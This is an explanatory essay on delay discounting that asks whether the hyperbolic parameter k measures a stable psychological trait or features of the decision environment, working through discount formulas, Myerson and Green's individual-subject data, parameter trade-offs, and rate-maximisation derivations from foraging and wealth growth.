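# Is the Hyperbolic Discount Rate a Psychological Trait or a Feature of the Decision Environment?

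## What the discount parameter measures and what would make it a trait

Delay discounting is the fall in the present value of a reward as the wait for it grows. Most people would rather have $100 today than in a year, and many would even choose it over a good deal more in a year. Psychologists study such choices in research on addiction, gambling and self-control. Economists, who usually speak of time preference, study them to explain saving and borrowing, and behavioural ecologists watch animals decide whether to wait for food.

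Researchers in all these fields tend to summarize a long series of choices with one number, the discount parameter k, which is higher for more impatient people. They disagree about what k describes. Many psychologists favor the trait reading, in which k reflects a lasting disposition of the chooser, much like a personality trait. In the environment reading, k mainly reflects the situation in which the choice arises, including how risky it is to wait, how soon another chance will come, and how fast money grows. To lower a patient's k, a clinician would have to work on the patient if the trait reading is right, and on the patient's circumstances if the environment reading is right.

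### From choices to a curve

A person who chooses $100 now over $200 in a year shows only that the delayed $200 is worth less than $100 to them today. The researcher then lowers the immediate amount to $80, then perhaps $60, until the person no longer cares which of the two they get. That immediate amount is the indifference point. *Delay discounting of different outcomes* (Odum, Becker and colleagues, 2020) lists the common ways of finding it: some researchers ask people to fill in the amount themselves, some use a fixed questionnaire, and some adjust the amount after every answer.

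One indifference point is enough to calculate k, but researchers normally collect several, at delays from days to decades. Suppose that to one person, $200 is worth $150 now if it comes in three months, $100 if it comes in a year and $50 if it comes in four years. Calculating k from these three points requires a formula for the curve through them, and three formulas dominate the literature.

The oldest discount function is the exponential, V = Ae^(−kD), which Paul Samuelson built into the standard economic model of choice over time in 1937. V is the present value, A the amount of the reward, D the delay, and e a constant, about 2.718. Value falls by the same proportion in every year of waiting. If $200 in a year is worth $100 now, then e^(−k) is one half and k is about 0.69 per year. Each further year of delay halves the value again, so $200 in four years is worth $12.50 now.

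Psychologists mostly use the hyperbola that James Mazur published in 1987, V = A/(1 + kD), which grew out of work on pigeons. *Survey of time preference, delay discounting models* (Doyle, 2013) reports that an earlier version made value proportional to 1/D, which gave an immediate reward infinite value, and that adding a constant to the denominator fixed this. For the invented person, 200/(1 + k) = 100, so k is 1 per year. The first year of delay halves the reward's value, as before, but each later year reduces it by a smaller proportion, so at a delay of four years the $200 is still worth 200/5, or $40.

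In 1995, Joel Myerson and Leonard Green fitted curves to the choices of twelve students, using a version of Mazur's hyperbola with the whole denominator raised to a power: V = A/(1 + kD)^s. When the exponent s is 1, this is Mazur's hyperbola. When s is below 1, the curve flattens at long delays. For example, if s is 0.5 and $200 in one year is worth $100 now, the square root of (1 + k) must equal 2, so k is 3 per year. The present value of $200 in four years is then 200/√13, or about $55.

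| Delay to $200 | Indifference point | Exponential (k = 0.69) | Hyperbola (k = 1) | Hyperbola with s = 0.5 (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $150 | $168 | $160 | $151 |
| 1 year | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 4 years | $50 | $12.50 | $40 | $55 |

All three curves here pass through the one-year point by construction. In practice, a computer finds the k that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the points. For Mazur's hyperbola and these three points, that k is 1.00 per year, and the curve misses the first and last points by $10 each. Adding the exponent reduces these misses to about $1 and $5, which is unsurprising because a curve with two adjustable numbers can bend in more ways than a curve with one.

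Doyle solves each formula for its rate. For the hyperbola this gives k = (A/V − 1)/D, so k can be calculated from a single indifference point. The invented person has a k of 1.33 at three months, 1.00 at one year and 0.75 at four years. A researcher who asked only about short delays would call this person more impatient than one who asked only about long delays would. So it is worth checking that the questions were the same before reading a difference in k as a difference between people or environments.

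A few people in most samples have very large values of k, so researchers usually analyse its logarithm. Some researchers join the indifference points with straight lines instead of fitting a formula, then measure the area underneath, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A smaller area means steeper discounting.

### Preference reversal

The hyperbola is famous in large part because it predicts changes of mind. Suppose the same person, with a k of 1 per year, must choose between $100 at one date and $150 a year later. The horizon, H, is the time from the decision to the earlier payment. The delay, D, from the earlier payment to the later one, is fixed at one year, so the total wait for the larger sum is H + D.

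If the $100 is available at once, H is zero and the $150 is worth 150/2 = $75, so the person takes the $100. Seen from four years ahead, the $100 is worth 100/5 = $20 and the $150 is worth 150/6 = $25, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. The two values are equal when H is one year. When H falls below one year, the person shows a preference reversal, switching to the smaller, sooner payment even though the only change is that both payments are nearer.

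An exponential discounter never reverses preference in this way. With k at 0.69, a year's delay halves the value of the larger sum relative to the smaller one at every horizon, so the person always prefers the $100. On the exponential curve, a reward loses value at a constant proportional rate, k, as the delay grows. On the hyperbola, the rate is k/(1 + kD), which starts at k and falls as the delay D lengthens, so an extra year's wait matters a great deal now but rather little when it is far off. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016) point out in *Measuring Time Preferences* that, conversely, if a person discounts each reward only by its delay and never reverses, the curve must be exponential.

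A person can reverse a preference without being a hyperbolic discounter. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, a review of discounting and health, gives the example of a dieter and a biscuit tin. The dieter has a planning system and a habit system, and both discount exponentially at the same rate. Away from the tin, only the planning system affects the choice, and it values the biscuit and the later weight loss equally. In front of the tin, the habit system adds the value it has stored from past biscuits. It has no stored value for weight loss because the dieter has never experienced any. The added value makes the dieter choose the biscuit, so a cue in the environment, the tin, causes the reversal.

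### The waiting time inside k

In all three formulas, k is multiplied by a delay, and the product must have no unit because the formula adds it to 1 or uses it in an exponent. The unit of k is therefore one over time, though Doyle mistakenly calls such rates dimensionless. A k of 1 per year equals 0.0027 per day, so values of k can't be compared unless their units are known.

The reciprocal, 1/k, is therefore a length of time. Setting D = 1/k in Mazur's hyperbola gives a value of A/2, so 1/k is the delay at which a reward has lost half its value, or its half-value time. An animal with a k of 0.2 per second has a half-value time of five seconds, and a person with a k of 0.01 per day has a half-value time of 100 days.

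Some tasks measure the half-value time directly. *Examining relationships between delay and probability discounting and perceived stress* describes one in which people choose between $50 now and $100 later. The delay gets shorter each time they choose the $50 and longer each time they choose the $100. Six choices produce an estimate of the half-value time, which can fall anywhere between about 26 seconds and 52 years. *Executive and motivational pathways to ADHD traits in the general population* describes a version with five choices that starts from a delay of three weeks. The researchers calculated k as one divided by the resulting delay.

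The half-value time equals 1/k only under the simple hyperbola. For the exponential it is 0.69/k, and for the version with an exponent it is (2^(1/s) − 1)/k, or 3/k when s is 0.5. The three curves in the table have quite different values of k but the same half-value time of one year, so the half-value time is safer to compare than k.

Defenders of the environment reading hope to match the time 1/k to an interval in the decision environment. Depending on the theory, that interval might be the wait until the next choice, the horizon of the decision, or the typical time before a promised reward falls through. The trait reading gives no reason to expect 1/k to match any of these.

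### Pure time preference, impulsivity and interest

People who write about k easily slip from the fitted number to broader notions, and those notions are not interchangeable. By itself, k is a summary of choices. Doyle suggests treating it as a hurdle: people work out the rate of return the later reward offers, or behave as if they had, and wait if it beats a "stable internally held rate". Doyle assumes this rate is stable only for the duration of the test, and expressly allows context, manipulation and ordinary fluctuation to change it, so the arithmetic doesn't commit anyone to either side of the dispute. Other arithmetic is also possible. The indifferent person in the opening example could be asking for 100 per cent simple interest on $100, or for a wage of $100 for a year of waiting.

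Pure time preference is much narrower. It means caring less about a future benefit only because it lies in the future, once every other reason for discounting has been removed. Among those other reasons, Cohen and colleagues mention mortality, since a person may not live to enjoy the reward, and myopia, the inability to foresee the future accurately. The biologist Peter Sozou proposed that all delay discounting might come from a falling subjective probability of ever getting the reward, as Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007) summarise in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*. Someone who discounted only for this reason could have a very high k and no pure time preference.

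The estimate of k also depends on how much a person enjoys each additional dollar. Suppose the invented person spends each payment on the day it arrives and enjoys money in proportion to its square root, so that $200 gives 14.1 units of satisfaction and $100 gives 10. Indifference between $100 now and $200 in a year then means that a year's delay reduces the value of satisfaction to 10/14.1, or 71%, of what it would be now. Applying the hyperbola to satisfaction instead of dollars lowers k from 1 to 0.41 per year. More than half of the apparent impatience came from the second $100 adding less satisfaction than the first.

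Most people also do not spend each payment on the day it arrives, so their choices can depend on the market interest rate, whether as the return on savings or the cost of borrowing. Someone who badly wants money today but can borrow at 20 per cent a year should choose the later $200, borrow $100 against it, repay $120 when it comes and keep the other $80. However impatient this person is, the later payment is the better deal. Cohen and colleagues conclude that choices about money directly measure the rate of return people require on it, and that inferring time preference from those choices takes strong assumptions. The obvious one is that people consume every payment when they receive it, which would be true only of someone with no access to credit or savings, or someone entirely without foresight. For a person who can borrow freely, k should settle near the bank's interest rate, which is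 a feature of the environment.

Impulsivity is the least precise of these notions. A tenant who takes $100 today instead of a larger sum later because the rent is due tomorrow may have thought about it all night, but will still score as a steep discounter. In *How many impulsivities?*, Green and Myerson give another argument against equating steep discounting with impulsivity. If taking the sooner reward is impulsive because it neglects the long run, then gambling on unlikely rewards should also be impulsive because it neglects the risk, and a single trait should underlie both. The same kind of curve describes how value falls with delay and with uncertainty, but they argue that different processes produce the two declines. If they are right, a curve's good fit is poor evidence about the process behind the choices.

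### Three readings and their predictions

Odum and colleagues define a trait as a persistent pattern that a person carries into different situations, and contrast it with state influences, which are fairly temporary effects of the situation. Differences between people in k are not enough to meet this definition. If k is a trait, people should also keep their positions relative to one another when measured again months later, which is called rank-order stability. A person who discounts money steeply should also discount food steeply, and should do so in a betting shop as well as in a café. Finally, k should predict behaviour outside the task, such as smoking or saving. Otherwise it would explain nothing, because a k calculated from someone's choices only redescribes those choices.

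A shift in average k between situations does not refute the trait reading, although a scrambling of people's rank order would. Suppose three people have k values of 0.5, 1 and 2 per year in the café, and 1, 2 and 4 in the betting shop. The situation has doubled everyone's k but left their order unchanged. Odum and colleagues would rightly count this as both a state effect and a trait effect. Stable k values over time are weaker evidence for a trait than they appear, because people's circumstances are also stable. Someone with an overdraft in March will often have one in September, and may give the same answers for that reason.

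The environment reading makes k depend on things that an experimenter can in principle change. If a delayed reward becomes less likely to arrive, k should rise. If the timing of the next opportunity or the rate at which wealth grows changes, k should move in the direction the theory specifies and, in stricter versions, by the specified amount. People who face the same situation should also have the same k. This prediction is bolder than the others and harder to test, because two people answering the same questionnaire may still face different situations. They may differ, for example, in their savings or in how much they trust the experimenter. Persistent differences in k therefore count against the environment reading only to the extent that the experimenter has equalised the relevant circumstances, which is easier with pigeons than with people.

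A third possibility, the learned-expectation reading, is that k reflects what a person has come to expect of their surroundings and carries into new choices. A child whose parents seldom kept their promises might reasonably grow into an adult who takes a smaller sum now over a larger one later. Story, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, favour a view of this kind. They suggest that long-lasting conditions produce trait-like differences between people, and that these differences shift when conditions change. In their model, k is the product of a person's risk aversion and the reward's volatility, so it depends on both the person and the environment. The review with the biscuit tin also treats lasting differences in discounting as adaptations to the environment, but allows them to be inherited as well as learned. An inherited adaptation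 would behave like any other trait within one lifetime, so only learned adaptations support a separate reading.

The learned-expectation reading is attractive but hard to test, because it shares predictions with both of its rivals. It predicts stable rank orders and consistency across tasks, as the trait reading does, as long as expectations change slowly. It also ties k to risk, timing and growth, as the environment reading does, though more to those a person has lived with than to those stated on the questionnaire. Its distinctive prediction is that two people with different pasts should differ in k when they enter the same new situation, then converge as they gain experience of it. But a supporter need not say how long this takes. If k adjusts within minutes, the reading is hard to tell from the environment reading, and if k has not adjusted after ten years, it is hard to tell from the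 trait reading. To test it properly, a researcher would have to name the period in advance and then follow newcomers long enough to see whether their k moves towards that of the people already there.

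## Myerson and Green's curves for twelve students

The twelve students whose choices gave Myerson and Green their exponent first took part in a study of age. In *Discounting of Delayed Rewards*, Green, Fry and Myerson (1994) asked children, young adults and older adults to choose between imaginary sums of money now and later. The children discounted most steeply and the older adults least, and one formula fitted all three groups' choices, with different parameter values for each group. A year later, in *Discounting of Delayed Rewards: Models of Individual Choice*, Myerson and Green fitted separate curves to the choices of each young adult from that study.

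The students chose between hypothetical amounts of money, and all of them saw the same choices on cards. The delayed reward was $1,000 in one set of choices and $10,000 in another, and it came after one of eight delays, from a week to 25 years. Each student therefore produced eight indifference points for each amount, enough for two curves per person.

### Averages and individuals

A curve fitted to the average of many people's choices can have a shape that no individual's curve has. Suppose one student discounts exponentially at 0.1 per month and another at 0.01 per month. Each additional year of waiting takes 70% off the reward's remaining value for the first student and 11% for the second. The average of their indifference points for $1,000 falls to $594 after one year, a drop of 41%. In the tenth year the average drops by only 11%, because the reward is by then worth almost nothing to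 the first student and nearly all of the average comes from the second. A researcher who saw only the average would find a falling discount rate, which is characteristic of a hyperbola, and might predict preference reversals that neither student would ever show.

The individual fits show that averaging can't fully explain the hyperbola. At $1,000, Mazur's hyperbola had a median R² of .952 across the students, against .852 for the exponential. R² is the share of the variation in a student's indifference points that the curve accounts for. The exponential therefore left about three times as much variation unexplained for a typical student, although both formulas have just one adjustable number.

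This result has held up fairly well in larger collections of individual curves. Cheng and González-Vallejo (2014), in *Hyperbolic Discounting*, fitted several formulas to 471 curves in 14 data sets, some from drug users and some from people without a drug problem. The simple hyperbola had a median R² of .881. It failed badly in one data set, in which 27 users of cocaine or methamphetamine chose between real sums of up to $100. The median R² there was zero, so for a typical participant the hyperbola fitted no better than a flat line at the average of the points.

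### One set of cards, many values of k

The students saw the same cards, but among those with usable estimates at $1,000, k ran from 0.006 to 17.4 per month, a range of nearly three thousand to one. The most patient of them valued $1,000 in a month at $994 now, and the least patient valued it at $54. If the task alone fixed k, their k values should have been similar.

The top of this range is partly an extrapolation, because a k of 17.4 per month implies a half-value time of less than two days and the shortest delay on the cards was a week. The fitted curve puts $1,000 in a week at about $200, so this student was certainly impatient, but it is hard to tell from the cards whether the half-value time was two days or one. At the other end, a k of 0.006 gives a half-value time of about 14 years, well inside the range of delays.

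These differences rule out only the simplest version of the environmental explanation, in which the environment is just the cards the students saw. Myerson and Green did not equalise the students' circumstances outside the laboratory, and could hardly have done so, so those circumstances may still explain the differences.

The data also don't support the simplest trait reading, in which each person has one k. The median k was 0.033 per month at $1,000 and 0.010 at $10,000, so the typical half-value time rose from about 30 months to 100. Multiplying the reward by ten cut Subject 1's k by a factor of eight, from 0.065 to 0.008, with the same delays and procedure. At those rates, a five-year wait would reduce the smaller reward to 20% of its face value for Subject 1, and the larger one to 68%. Green, Myerson and McFadden later studied this magnitude effect in *Rate of temporal discounting decreases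 with amount of reward* (1997), using delayed rewards from $100 to $100,000.

The trait reading can still hold if the students kept the same order across amounts, but a statement such as "Subject 1 has a k of 0.065" is incomplete without the amount, much as a running speed is incomplete without the distance.

### What the exponent was for

Myerson and Green then let the exponent s vary. It differed from 1 in eight of the twelve students, so the simple hyperbola had the wrong shape for most of them, even though it fitted rather well. McKerchar and colleagues (2009), in *A comparison of four models of delay discounting in humans*, later repeated the analysis with 64 undergraduates and found exponents significantly below 1 at the group level. The better fit does not seem to come only from the extra parameter. When Cheng and González-Vallejo used a criterion that penalises a formula for each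 parameter, the version with the exponent still scored better than the simple hyperbola in all 14 data sets.

The exponent s also had a psychological meaning. People may not perceive a sum of money, or a wait, in proportion to its size. Suppose the subjective size of a sum is its amount raised to a power q, and the waiting term, 1 + kD, is raised to its own power, p. A person is then indifferent between V now and A later when V^q = A^q/(1 + kD)^p. Taking the q-th root of both sides gives V = A/(1 + kD)^(p/q), which is Myerson and Green's formula with s equal to p/q. Someone with p at 0.4 and q at 0.8 has an s of 0.5. An s of 1 doesn't prove that perception is undistorted, because someone with p and q both at 0.5 has the same s as someone who perceives both time and money in exact proportion.

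If s reflects how a person perceives time and money, it should stay the same across that person's choices. Myerson and Green found that s rarely depended on the amount. They proposed s as the variable that distinguishes individuals, and wrote that it could be expected to "remain constant when the same individual confronts different choice situations". They did not claim this for k, which they tied to the choice situations people meet outside the laboratory. They derived k in one case from the time between opportunities to choose and in another from the risk of losing a delayed reward.

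In Myerson and Green's account, the trait-like number is s. People often summarise the paper as treating k as a trait, an important mistake because it makes a source for something like the environment reading appear to support the rival reading. Two students who see the same cards can have different values of k because their lives have given them different expectations, which puts the account close to the learned-expectation reading. The fall in k at $10,000 might also fit, if people come across chances to gain $10,000 less often than chances to gain $1,000. But this is a conjecture about the students' lives, which the card task did not measure. Members of the same research group have remained wary of a general trait. *When immediate losses are followed by delayed gains*, a later paper on mixed outcomes, calls it "overly optimistic" to assume that a single discounting process or trait underlies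 every decision.

However, the evidence that s is a personal constant was thin. The twelve students made imaginary choices in one session, so Myerson and Green could not know whether a student's s would be the same a month later, for food, or for money the student would really receive. They also compared only two amounts, and with eight points per curve, a student's s would have to change a good deal to be distinguishable from noise. Their finding that s rarely depended on amount could therefore reflect a weak test rather than a constant s.

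Larger data sets give a mixed answer. Cheng and González-Vallejo had five comparisons in which the same people discounted a larger reward less steeply than a smaller one. On average, s did not change between the amounts, which they took as tentative support for a constant s. But s was significantly lower for the larger reward in two of the comparisons, significantly higher in one, and not reliably different in the other two. Changes in opposite directions cancelled out in the average, so the five comparisons are weaker support than it suggests. Other experiments have found s fairly steady over a wide range of delayed amounts, so Myerson and Green may still be right.

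### How k and s trade off

One of Subject 9's fitted curves has a k of 0.0002 per month and an s of 46.6, which give a half-value time of (2^(1/46.6) − 1)/0.0002, or about 75 months. Rounding in the published k makes this figure approximate, but Subject 9 plainly halved the value of a reward within several years, like many of the other students. Reading k alone, as if it came from the simple hyperbola, would give a half-value time of 1/k, or 5,000 months. That is more than four hundred years, and it would make Subject 9 seem far more patient than the full curve implies.

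The two numbers can take such odd values because their effects on the curve overlap. Near a delay of zero, the curve falls at a proportional rate of k times s, so a tiny k and a huge s can produce the same early decline as moderate values of both. Separating the two requires choices at longer delays, and sometimes even those separate them poorly. In the table below, the first curve is Subject 9's, and the other two have the same half-value time but smaller exponents. Each entry is the present value of $1,000.

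| Curve | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.0002, s = 46.6 (Subject 9) | $894 | $574 | $331 | $66 |
| k = 0.00096, s = 10 | $892 | $572 | $337 | $80 |
| k = 0.0133, s = 1 | $862 | $555 | $384 | $200 |

The k in the second row is almost five times the k in the first, but the two curves are never more than about $14 apart at these delays. Slightly different answers on a few cards could move the best fit from one to the other. The third curve, the simple hyperbola, differs clearly from both at 25 years. So Subject 9's data could show that s was well above 1, but could hardly show whether it was 10 or 46.6.

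The fitted values are extreme because the formula turns into an exponential as s grows and k shrinks with their product held fixed. Subject 9's curve is already so close to an exponential that one with the same half-value time gives $62 at 25 years. The fitting program had to approximate a constant discount rate with a formula that reaches it only when s is infinite. Subject 9 is therefore also an exception to the hyperbola's general success among the twelve.

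Cheng and González-Vallejo report a participant at the opposite extreme, with a k of 5.6 × 10¹¹ and an s of 0.0711. With these values, a reward loses about 85% of its value in the first unit of time, whether that is a day or a month, and then hardly changes. The participant disliked any wait but cared little how long it was, and the formula could express this only with an absurdly large k. The fit was also poor. The researchers counted 22 such outliers for this formula, slightly under 5% of the curves.

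The trade-off also appears in ordinary cases, not just in outliers that are easy to spot and remove. In all 14 data sets, people with a higher k tended to have a lower s, with rank correlations from −.35 to −.93. Cheng and González-Vallejo then compared k with the area under each person's indifference points, which measures steepness without any formula. The k of the simple hyperbola was closely related to the area in most data sets. When s was free to vary, k was reliably related to the area in only three of the 14, but when they controlled for s statistically, the relationship returned in 13. So k is still informative about impatience when the formula includes an exponent, but only when interpreted together with s.

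A correlation between k and s need not reflect differences between people. In *The case of muddled units in temporal discounting*, Vincent and Stewart (2020) simulated 200 choosers with identical parameters whose answers contained some random variation. They used a related formula by the psychologist Howard Rachlin, V = A/(1 + kD^s), in which the exponent applies only to the delay. The estimated parameters still differed between choosers, and the errors in k and s were correlated. Part of the problem was specific to Rachlin's formula, in which the unit of k changes with s. Myerson and Green's version avoids this, so its values of k can at least be compared. But Vincent and Stewart warn that trade-offs between parameters are common and hard to detect when a researcher computes only the best pair of values for each person. This is a problem for Myerson and Green's proposal to treat s as the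 personal variable, since an error in k can look like a difference in s.

Comparing s alone can even reverse which of two groups looks more patient. Cheng and González-Vallejo compared 56 people dependent on heroin with 56 others matched on age, sex, education and income. For a delayed reward of 200 yuan, the heroin users were the less patient group, with a median k about fourteen times as high. Their median s was 0.333, compared with 0.653 among the others. A smaller s makes a curve shallower if k stays the same, so s alone would make the heroin users look more patient. In these data k differed between the groups and also fell as the reward grew, so Cheng and González-Vallejo called k "a mixed measure of person and task level effects".

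Lanphear (2021), in *Addressing the interdependency of k and s parameters in hyperboloid discounting models*, tried two remedies. The first gave everyone the same s and compared the resulting values of k, and the second let both numbers vary and calculated the half-value time from the pair. Both worked, but the half-value time agreed more closely than the fixed-s k with the area under the indifference points. A reward loses half its value nearly four times as fast on a curve with the heroin users' median k and s as on a curve with the other group's medians. This figure is rough, because the median k and the median s may belong to different people. By this measure, the heroin users still discount more steeply, but by a much smaller factor than the fourteen that k alone suggests.

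## Deriving the parameter from waiting time, horizon and growth

Myerson and Green fitted the hyperbola to their students' answers and also derived it. They described a situation in which anyone who wants as much money as possible in the long run will discount hyperbolically, with k equal to one divided by a waiting time. The derivation does not refer to the chooser's temperament. If it is right, and if the waiting time can be found in people's lives, researchers can predict k without asking anyone to make a choice, which is what the environment reading most needs.

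### The choice gap

Suppose a person chooses a reward of size A, receives it after a delay D, and then waits a further time m, the choice gap, for the next opportunity to choose. That opportunity offers the same options, and the rounds continue indefinitely. A round lasts m + D, so someone who always makes this choice earns, per unit of time,

A/(m + D).

Myerson and Green take this rate as the value of the reward. An immediate reward V involves no delay, so its round lasts only m and it earns V/m. The person is indifferent between the two when the rates are equal:

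V/m = A/(m + D).

Multiplying both sides by m gives V = Am/(m + D), and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by m gives

V = A/(1 + D/m).

This is Mazur's hyperbola with k = 1/m, so a reward loses half its value when its delay equals the choice gap. With a gap of 30 months, a $1,000 reward delayed by 30 months arrives once every 60 months and yields $16.67 a month. An immediate $500 every 30 months yields the same.

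A short gap between opportunities produces steep discounting because a given delay lengthens a short round by a larger proportion. Adding a month to a one-month round doubles its length and halves the person's earnings, whereas adding a month to a 30-month round reduces them by about 3%. People should therefore be more impatient when opportunities are more frequent, which is perhaps the opposite of what one would guess.

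The students' median k for $1,000, 0.033 per month, implies an m of about 30 months. Even an "immediate" payment takes some time to collect and spend, so Myerson and Green considered whether m could be the minimum wait between choosing a reward and consuming it. They found 30 months too long for such a wait, but plausible for a choice gap. Across the students, m would range from about two days to 14 years.

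The lower end of this range is hard to believe. A student with a chance to gain $1,000 every two days or so would be making around $200,000 a year. That student's k was partly extrapolated, so it should not be given much weight. A more general problem is that Myerson and Green had no separate measurement of how often any student met such opportunities. Until someone measures or sets the gap between opportunities independently, m is just another way of writing 1/k. Experimenters can set this gap for pigeons and starlings, which is one reason the animal evidence matters so much to this dispute.

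The estimate of m also depends on the exponent s. If people's perception of money and time is distorted in the way s allows for, the same steps lead to V = A/(1 + D/m)^s. The parameter k is still 1/m, but the half-value time is now (2^(1/s) − 1)m. If s is 0.5, a half-value time of 30 months implies a gap of only 10 months.

### An older equation from foraging

Behavioural ecologists had an equation of this form long before psychologists fitted hyperbolas to choices about money. In 1959 the ecologist C. S. Holling published a model of how much a predator eats. Suppose a predator finds λ prey per hour of searching, gains A from each, and needs h hours to catch and eat it, during which it cannot search. Its intake per hour is

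λA/(1 + λh).

Dividing the top and bottom by λ gives A/(1/λ + h). The average search time, 1/λ, corresponds to the choice gap, and the handling time, h, to the delay. Green and Myerson made this connection in a 1996 paper on risk and waiting time. In Holling's notation, k is λ, the rate at which the predator meets prey, which an ecologist can measure in the field.

Bateson and Kacelnik (1996), in *Rate currencies and the foraging starling*, explain that classical foraging models assume animals maximise their long-term rate of intake, the expected amount of food divided by the expected time, because this minimises the opportunities lost while pursuing each item. A year later, Kacelnik used rate maximisation to give hyperbolic discounting a rationale. He complained that the hyperbola had been accepted only because it described data efficiently, while the exponential had a rationale but described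 the data badly.

Kacelnik also drew a diagram of the preference reversal. Time runs along the horizontal axis, and each reward is a vertical bar at the moment it arrives. A straight line from the moment of decision to the top of a bar has a slope equal to the reward divided by the wait. When both rewards are far off, the line to the taller, later bar is steeper. As the moment of decision gets closer to them, the line to the shorter, earlier bar steepens faster and eventually becomes the steeper one.

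### What the chooser gives up by waiting

Maximising the ratio of reward to time is not always the best policy, even for an animal that only wants food. Fawcett, McNamara and Houston, in *When is it adaptive to be patient?*, work out when it is. An animal that could gain γ per minute elsewhere loses γD by waiting D minutes for a reward R. It should therefore compare the options by R − γD, after reducing R for the chance that the reward disappears during the wait.

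The source of γ depends on whether the animal will face the choice again. γ is a fixed background rate if the animal chooses once and then returns to ordinary foraging, but if it faces the same choice repeatedly, γ is the rate of reward it gets from those choices. Fawcett and colleagues show that in an endless series of such choices, the animal does best by maximising reward per unit of time.

A hypothetical bird shows how much this matters. It can have 4 seeds after one minute or 12 seeds after five, and waiting carries a constant hazard rate of 0.05 per minute. Elsewhere it would find one seed a minute. In a one-off choice, after allowing for the hazard and subtracting the seeds it could have found elsewhere, the small reward is worth 2.8 seeds and the large one 4.3, so the bird should wait for the 12 seeds. If both rewards are 20 minutes further off, both are worse than foraging elsewhere,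 and a bird that has to pick one should pick the 4 seeds to get away sooner. In repeated choices, the small reward gives the higher rate, at 3.8 seeds a minute compared with 1.9. With the extra 20 minutes, the large reward gives the higher rate, at 0.14 seeds a minute compared with 0.07.

| | 1 minute or 5 minutes | 21 minutes or 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One-off choice | 12 seeds | 4 seeds |
| Repeated choice | 4 seeds | 12 seeds |

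The two kinds of choice produce opposite preference reversals. Experiments mostly find the pattern in the lower row, which favours the repeated-choice derivation. But Fawcett and colleagues found that this derivation does not produce the magnitude effect. Making every reward ten times larger also makes every rate ten times larger, so the bird's choices stay the same. Their one-off model does produce a magnitude effect when food is available elsewhere, but then the preference reversal goes the wrong way. No single version of their model produced both the magnitude effect and the reversal that experiments mostly find.

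A more recent derivation from neuroscience can produce both. Sutlief, Walters and colleagues, in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, divide an animal's time into the time it spends on the reward under consideration and all the time in between, and they let the animal earn something in between. Written with the symbols used above, and with ρ for the reward earned per unit of time during the gap, their result is

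V = (A − ρD) × m/(m + D).

When ρ is zero, this is Myerson and Green's formula. When ρ is positive, each unit of waiting also costs ρ, which is a smaller share of a large reward than of a small one. If a person earns $200 in a gap of 30 months, a delay of 30 months reduces $1,000 to $400 and $10,000 to $4,900. The larger sum keeps 49% of its value and the smaller one 40%, which is a magnitude effect. Adding the same delay to both options still shifts the choice towards the larger reward, as it usually does in experiments.

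The drawback is that the curve is no longer a hyperbola. It reaches zero when the delay D equals A/ρ, because the person could earn as much in that time by doing something else. A promised $1,000 two months away would be worth nothing to a student who earns $500 a month. Yet most of Myerson and Green's students, who surely had some income, put a considerable value on $1,000 to be received in a year.

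The formula fails here because it assumes that waiting occupies the chooser. Handling prey occupies a predator, but waiting for a cheque leaves a student free to work, study and accept other cheques. Fawcett and colleagues make a similar point about a fruit-eating animal that waits for fruit to ripen. It can feed elsewhere in the meantime, so it loses no opportunities by waiting, and the argument for maximising a rate does not apply. Most choices in discounting questionnaires are closer to waiting for fruit than to handling prey.

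Kacelnik answered this by suggesting that people apply to one-off choices a rule that evolved for repeated ones. That could well be true, and it would explain why people discount hyperbolically when they lose nothing by waiting. But the m in an evolved rule need not correspond to anything in the present choice, so changing the present gap might not change k. An evolved rule common to everyone also can't explain why one student's k was thousands of times another's. That difference would require people to learn m from their own lives, which is the learned-expectation reading.

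The rate derivation still allows k to be partly a trait. Sutlief and colleagues propose that people and animals make mistakes in these choices because they give too little weight to the time outside the pursuit relative to the time inside it. Someone who counts only half of the time outside behaves as if m were half as long, which doubles k. If this weight varies between people and is stable in each person, two people in the same environment will have different k values, which depend on both the actual interval and the weight each person gives it.

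### Four ways for wealth to grow

*Microfoundations of Discounting* (Adamou, Berman and colleagues, 2020) presents an economic theory whose central distinction is whether waiting ties up the chooser. It assumes that people choose whichever payment makes their wealth grow faster, that the payments are certain, and that people have no bias towards the present. Both this version and the one published in *Decision Analysis* in 2021 describe the same four forms of discounting, which follow from two facts about the chooser's circumstances.

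One of these facts is the time frame. Adamou and colleagues illustrate it with two workers. Denise is a day labourer who picks one job each evening for the next day. She can do only one job a day, so finishing early doesn't bring her next choice forward. Her time frame is fixed, so she should measure growth over the whole period up to the later payment, H + D, whichever job she picks. Fiona is a freelancer who can start a new project as soon as she finishes the last. Her time frame is adaptive, so she should measure growth over H if she takes the earlier payment and over H + D if she takes the later one.

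The other fact is how wealth grows. Under additive growth, a person gains money at a rate that does not depend on how much they have, as with a wage. The growth rate is the change in wealth divided by the elapsed time, in dollars per year. Under multiplicative growth, wealth earns returns that themselves earn returns, as with an investment. The growth rate is the change in the logarithm of wealth divided by the elapsed time, in per cent per year.

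The combinations are easiest to follow with a choice between $100 at one date and $150 a year later.

Denise, who earns a wage and has no investments, divides both payments by the same period. This can't change which payment is larger, so she doesn't discount at all and takes the $150 however long the wait.

If Denise can invest at a rate r, she should compare the $150 with what the $100 would have grown to by the time the $150 arrives. At 3% a year it would grow to about $103, so she still waits. In general, she is indifferent when the earlier payment multiplied by e^(rD) equals the later one. This is exponential discounting, with the return on her investments as the discount rate. Nineteenth-century economists used "rate of discount" in this sense, for a riskless interest rate in the money market.

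Fiona, with additive growth, compares payments per unit of time. Any regular income she has adds the same amount to both rates and cancels out. She is indifferent between an earlier payment A₁ and a later payment A₂ when

A₁/H = A₂/(H + D),

and rearranging gives A₁/A₂ = 1/(1 + D/H). This is a hyperbola in the delay, with k = 1/H.

If Fiona can also invest, and the payments are small compared with her wealth, the ratio is close to e^(−rD)/(1 + D/H), the product of the exponential and the hyperbola.

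| | Additive growth | Multiplicative growth |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time frame | No discounting | e^(−rD) |
| Adaptive time frame | 1/(1 + D/H) | e^(−rD)/(1 + D/H), for small payments |

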